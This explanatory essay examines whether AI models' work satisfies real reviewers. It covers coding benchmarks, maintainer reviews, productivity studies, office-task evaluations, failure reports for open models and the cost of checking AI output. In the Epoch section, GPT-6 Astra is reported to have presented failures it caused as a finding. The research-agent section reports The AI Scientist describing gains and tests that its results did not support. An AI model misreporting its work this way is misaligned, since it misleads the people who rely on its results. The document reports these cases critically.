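The medical trials measured what happened when doctors and patients used a model. The nearest equivalent in software and office work is a task study, in which researchers give a model assignments from people's jobs and ask somebody who would use the result whether it is good enough. These assignments often leave out details that a colleague would know or ask about, whereas benchmark questions usually include everything that matters and have answers a program can mark. Task studies are small because expert judgement takes time.

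### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Programmers propose a change to a shared project in a "pull request". A maintainer, someone responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it into the main code. The maintainer may reject a change that passes all the automatic tests, for example because it ignores the project's conventions or will be hard to modify later.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tries to capture the maintainer's decision on whether to merge code. According to Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) in *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They wrote criteria for each task and marked some as "blockers", meaning that failing one would stop a merge. Automatic tests check most of the behaviour, and a language model judges qualities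 such as readability. Agents must also write their own tests, which have to fail on the original code to show that they detect the fault.

A solution that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets:

score = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and xᵢ is 1 if the solution meets it and 0 if not.

One task asks for a new function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The program behaves correctly, so it would have passed an ordinary test of its output. But if somebody later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line of a long warning will go to the new place. The maintainer had decided that this fault should prevent the code from being accepted.

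Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks, 43% more blockers and new criteria for thoroughness. For example, if the request mentions a bug that also exists in neighbouring code, the agent should fix it in both places. The table shows five of the eight models Cognition compared.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
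| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The difference between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from about 10 points to 28. Some models may be much better than others at inferring the unstated parts of a request, though the larger tasks could also explain the increase.

In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. The score is an average across solutions, not a merge rate. A solution that misses any blocker scores zero, and none can score more than 100%, so at least 49.1% of solutions must have cleared every blocker. If the solutions that cleared them earned 90% of the available points on average, they would make up about 55% of all solutions.

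No maintainer reviews the individual solutions, so the result depends on how well the written criteria reflect a maintainer's judgement. Cognition keeps the tasks private, which guards against leaked answers but also prevents outsiders from checking the tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page rates the earlier version "Not enough info". Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer false passes than on SWE-Bench Pro, but that benchmark is a modest standard because many of its tasks turned out to be broken.

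### When maintainers do the marking

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models, without being told whether a person or a model had written them. The main results cover only changes that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark OpenAI no longer reports.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with automatic tests, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, and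 others because they broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem.

The adjustment is imprecise because it relies on only 47 human changes. The true acceptance rate for human changes could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. But without the adjustment the difference is even larger, at 35 points, and it appears in all three projects studied.

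The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a change after a first review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR saw some sign that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but it disappeared when only the best models of their time were included.

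### Twice as many changes at one company

Benchmarks can't show what happens when hundreds of programmers use these tools every day. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

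Output per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. They link about a 1.46-fold increase to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and the data can't show how much of it came from AI. The median pull request nearly doubled in size, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

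The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weaker evidence that AI-written code is reliable, because someone has to notice a fault before anyone reverses the change, and some faults appear only years later. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues can't tell whether these fixes corrected old faults or new ones in AI-written code, although developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

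The company was also a favourable place to try AI, with unlimited tool budgets and many new projects. In code repositories created since 2022, a developer's output rose by 44% after they started using AI. In older repositories, the increase was 12% and not statistically significant.

### More code, few extra releases

A pull request is still only a step toward finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several stages of software production for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of using all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone.

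| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. People still have to review the code and prepare each release, so faster writing helps only until those steps run out of capacity. In economic terms, they estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage at which the two have equal weight, the standard formula with that elasticity is

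Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where Y is the stage's output, X is what AI supplies and H is human effort. If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. Even if X then grows without limit while H stays the same, Y can't exceed 1.26.

This result could mean that the code is unreliable and needs careful review, but it could also occur with flawless code if people took just as long to decide what to build and to prepare a release. The study is therefore weak evidence about reliability by itself. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps became more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

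The two studies are compatible. The study by He and colleagues covers work only up to the pull request, and Demirer and colleagues also found a large increase at that stage. The company may therefore have doubled its pull requests without doubling what its customers received.

### Two tests of office work and freelance projects

The gap between tests and useful work was even harder to interpret in other occupations, because two prominent studies in autumn 2025 reached very different results. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, from law to nursing. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, and others in the same occupation compared the model's result with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons.

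The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 freelance projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for pay. Judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. GPT-5 succeeded on 1.7%, though it had matched or beaten the expert in about four in ten GDPval comparisons.

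Both studies judged output against a human professional's work, so the choice of tasks probably accounts for most of the difference. GDPval mostly asks for documents, spreadsheets and slides, and supplies the files needed to make them. The freelance projects include animation, architectural drawings and video games, and took people several times as long on average as GDPval's tasks. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, as METR's time horizons also show. A model that can draft a good legal memo may have no way to check whether a 3D design looks right. Neither score measures how often models succeed at office work in general, and both describe models from 2025.

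### Epoch AI's own assignments

More recently, Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, giving them 11 realistic tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. But Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

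The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. This error is more serious than a crash, because a reader who didn't check the set-up would draw a false conclusion.

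Epoch AI removed one basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and its staff now partly automate that step. Removing such tasks is a sensible way to keep the test useful, but the average score then leaves out work the models have already mastered. In a later test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that these two models and four others still fell short of the employee standard, even though the two then topped Epoch AI's own capability index. The test used only a few tasks from one research organisation, so the result may not hold for other offices, but it shows that a model can lead on benchmarks without being ready to take over a job.

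### Faults outside the model

Some failures at work have causes other than the model. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified 705 failures that people reported while running or further training open models from the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families on their own computers.

| What the user saw | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The program crashed | 431 | 61.1% |
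| Wrong or faulty output | 239 | 33.9% |
| The program froze | 19 | 2.7% |
| Poor performance | 16 | 2.3% |

Yu and colleagues trace 45.7% of the failures to the computing environment, such as incompatible software versions, and 25.4% to users' settings. In 54 of the 431 crashes, for example, the graphics processor ran out of memory. A better model would not have prevented these failures, and a user of an online service like ChatGPT would never see most of them.

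Yu and colleagues conclude that the main reliability problems of open models lie in the surrounding software, not the models themselves. But their evidence shows what stops people from running a model, not how often a running model is wrong. They collected reports from before late April 2025 on the models' official GitHub pages, where people go for help when a program won't run. Their search terms included "crash", "error" and "incorrect" but not "hallucination". Someone who receives a plausible but false answer may not notice, and has little reason to report it there if they do.

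### Fluent reports with weak evidence

It is harder to tell whether the model or its software caused an error in research agents, which search the literature, sometimes run experiments, and write a report. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an agent can go wrong at each stage. Its argument is based on other people's studies, and it doesn't measure how common these errors are.

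Several of the examples come from The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that plans experiments, runs them and writes papers. In one case, it was asked to reduce the computing power needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Accuracy went up, but so did the computing power used, and its paper still reported improved efficiency. In another case, it planned a test with several settings. Later versions of its code used only one, but its paper described the full test. In an independent evaluation, 5 of the system's 12 proposed experiments failed because of coding errors.

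Rasheed and colleagues blame the design of the system for much of this. The original requirements exist only as text near the start of a long record, where the model may overlook them, and no part of the program checks the results against them. A reviewing agent often doesn't help, because it works from the same record as the writer. If this explanation is right, fairly ordinary software that stores each requirement and tests the finished work against it would prevent some of these errors. But the model also wrote a claim that its own results contradicted, and better record-keeping wouldn't necessarily prevent that kind of error.

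Citation errors have a similar mixture of causes. Search tools commonly find sources by similarity of meaning, so a search for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" may return a paper that found the opposite, since it discusses the same treatment and symptom. The model then cites the paper without checking that it supports the claim. Rasheed and colleagues cite a study in which research agents' citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%.

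Even if sources support 80% of the cited claims, a report with 30 of them would have about six that are unsupported. The reader doesn't know which six, so they have to check all 30. At five minutes each, that takes two and a half hours, however quickly the agent wrote the report. Rasheed and colleagues propose measuring this "audit effort" directly, along with how many claims link to a specific passage and whether those passages support the claims.

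### When checking costs more than it saves

Suppose a task takes a person H minutes by hand, checking the AI's version takes C minutes, and the AI's version is acceptable with probability p. If the person has to redo every rejected version by hand, the average time per task is

C + (1 − p) × H

so the AI saves time only if C is less than p × H. The table assumes that a task takes 60 minutes by hand and 15 minutes to check, and that the check catches every error. Its last column compares checking everything with checking nothing.

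| Acceptable results | Average time with checking | Time saved | Skipping the check pays if an uncaught error costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63 minutes | −3 minutes | 1.3 hours |
| 50% | 45 minutes | 15 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 39 minutes | 3.5 hours |
| 99% | 15.6 minutes | 44.4 minutes | 26 hours |

Raising accuracy from 90% to 99% removes nine-tenths of the errors, but it saves only about five more minutes per task if somebody still checks everything, because most of the remaining time is spent checking. People save more time when they can stop checking, which is reasonable for a draft internal memo but much less so for a change to a payment system.

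In practice, the time AI saves doesn't always exceed the time spent checking its work. He et al. cite experiments in which programmers finished isolated tasks 21–56% faster with AI. They also cite METR's 2025 study, in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI, though the tools it tested are now old. METR suggests that the gap between passing tests and satisfying a maintainer may partly explain the slowdown, since code that looks finished can still need a lot of work.

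The company that He and colleagues studied dealt with the growing review burden largely by having people check less. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, automatic AI review rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. After the first human review, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author.

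The pattern is less clear in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers more than 2,000 code repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. The difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

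Less human review could be sound if most of the changes are harmless and the automatic reviewers catch the rest. The company's steady rate of reversals is consistent with that, but the rate would also stay steady at first if faults were building up in code that nobody had read closely. He and colleagues had no data on service failures or on how hard the code had become to maintain.
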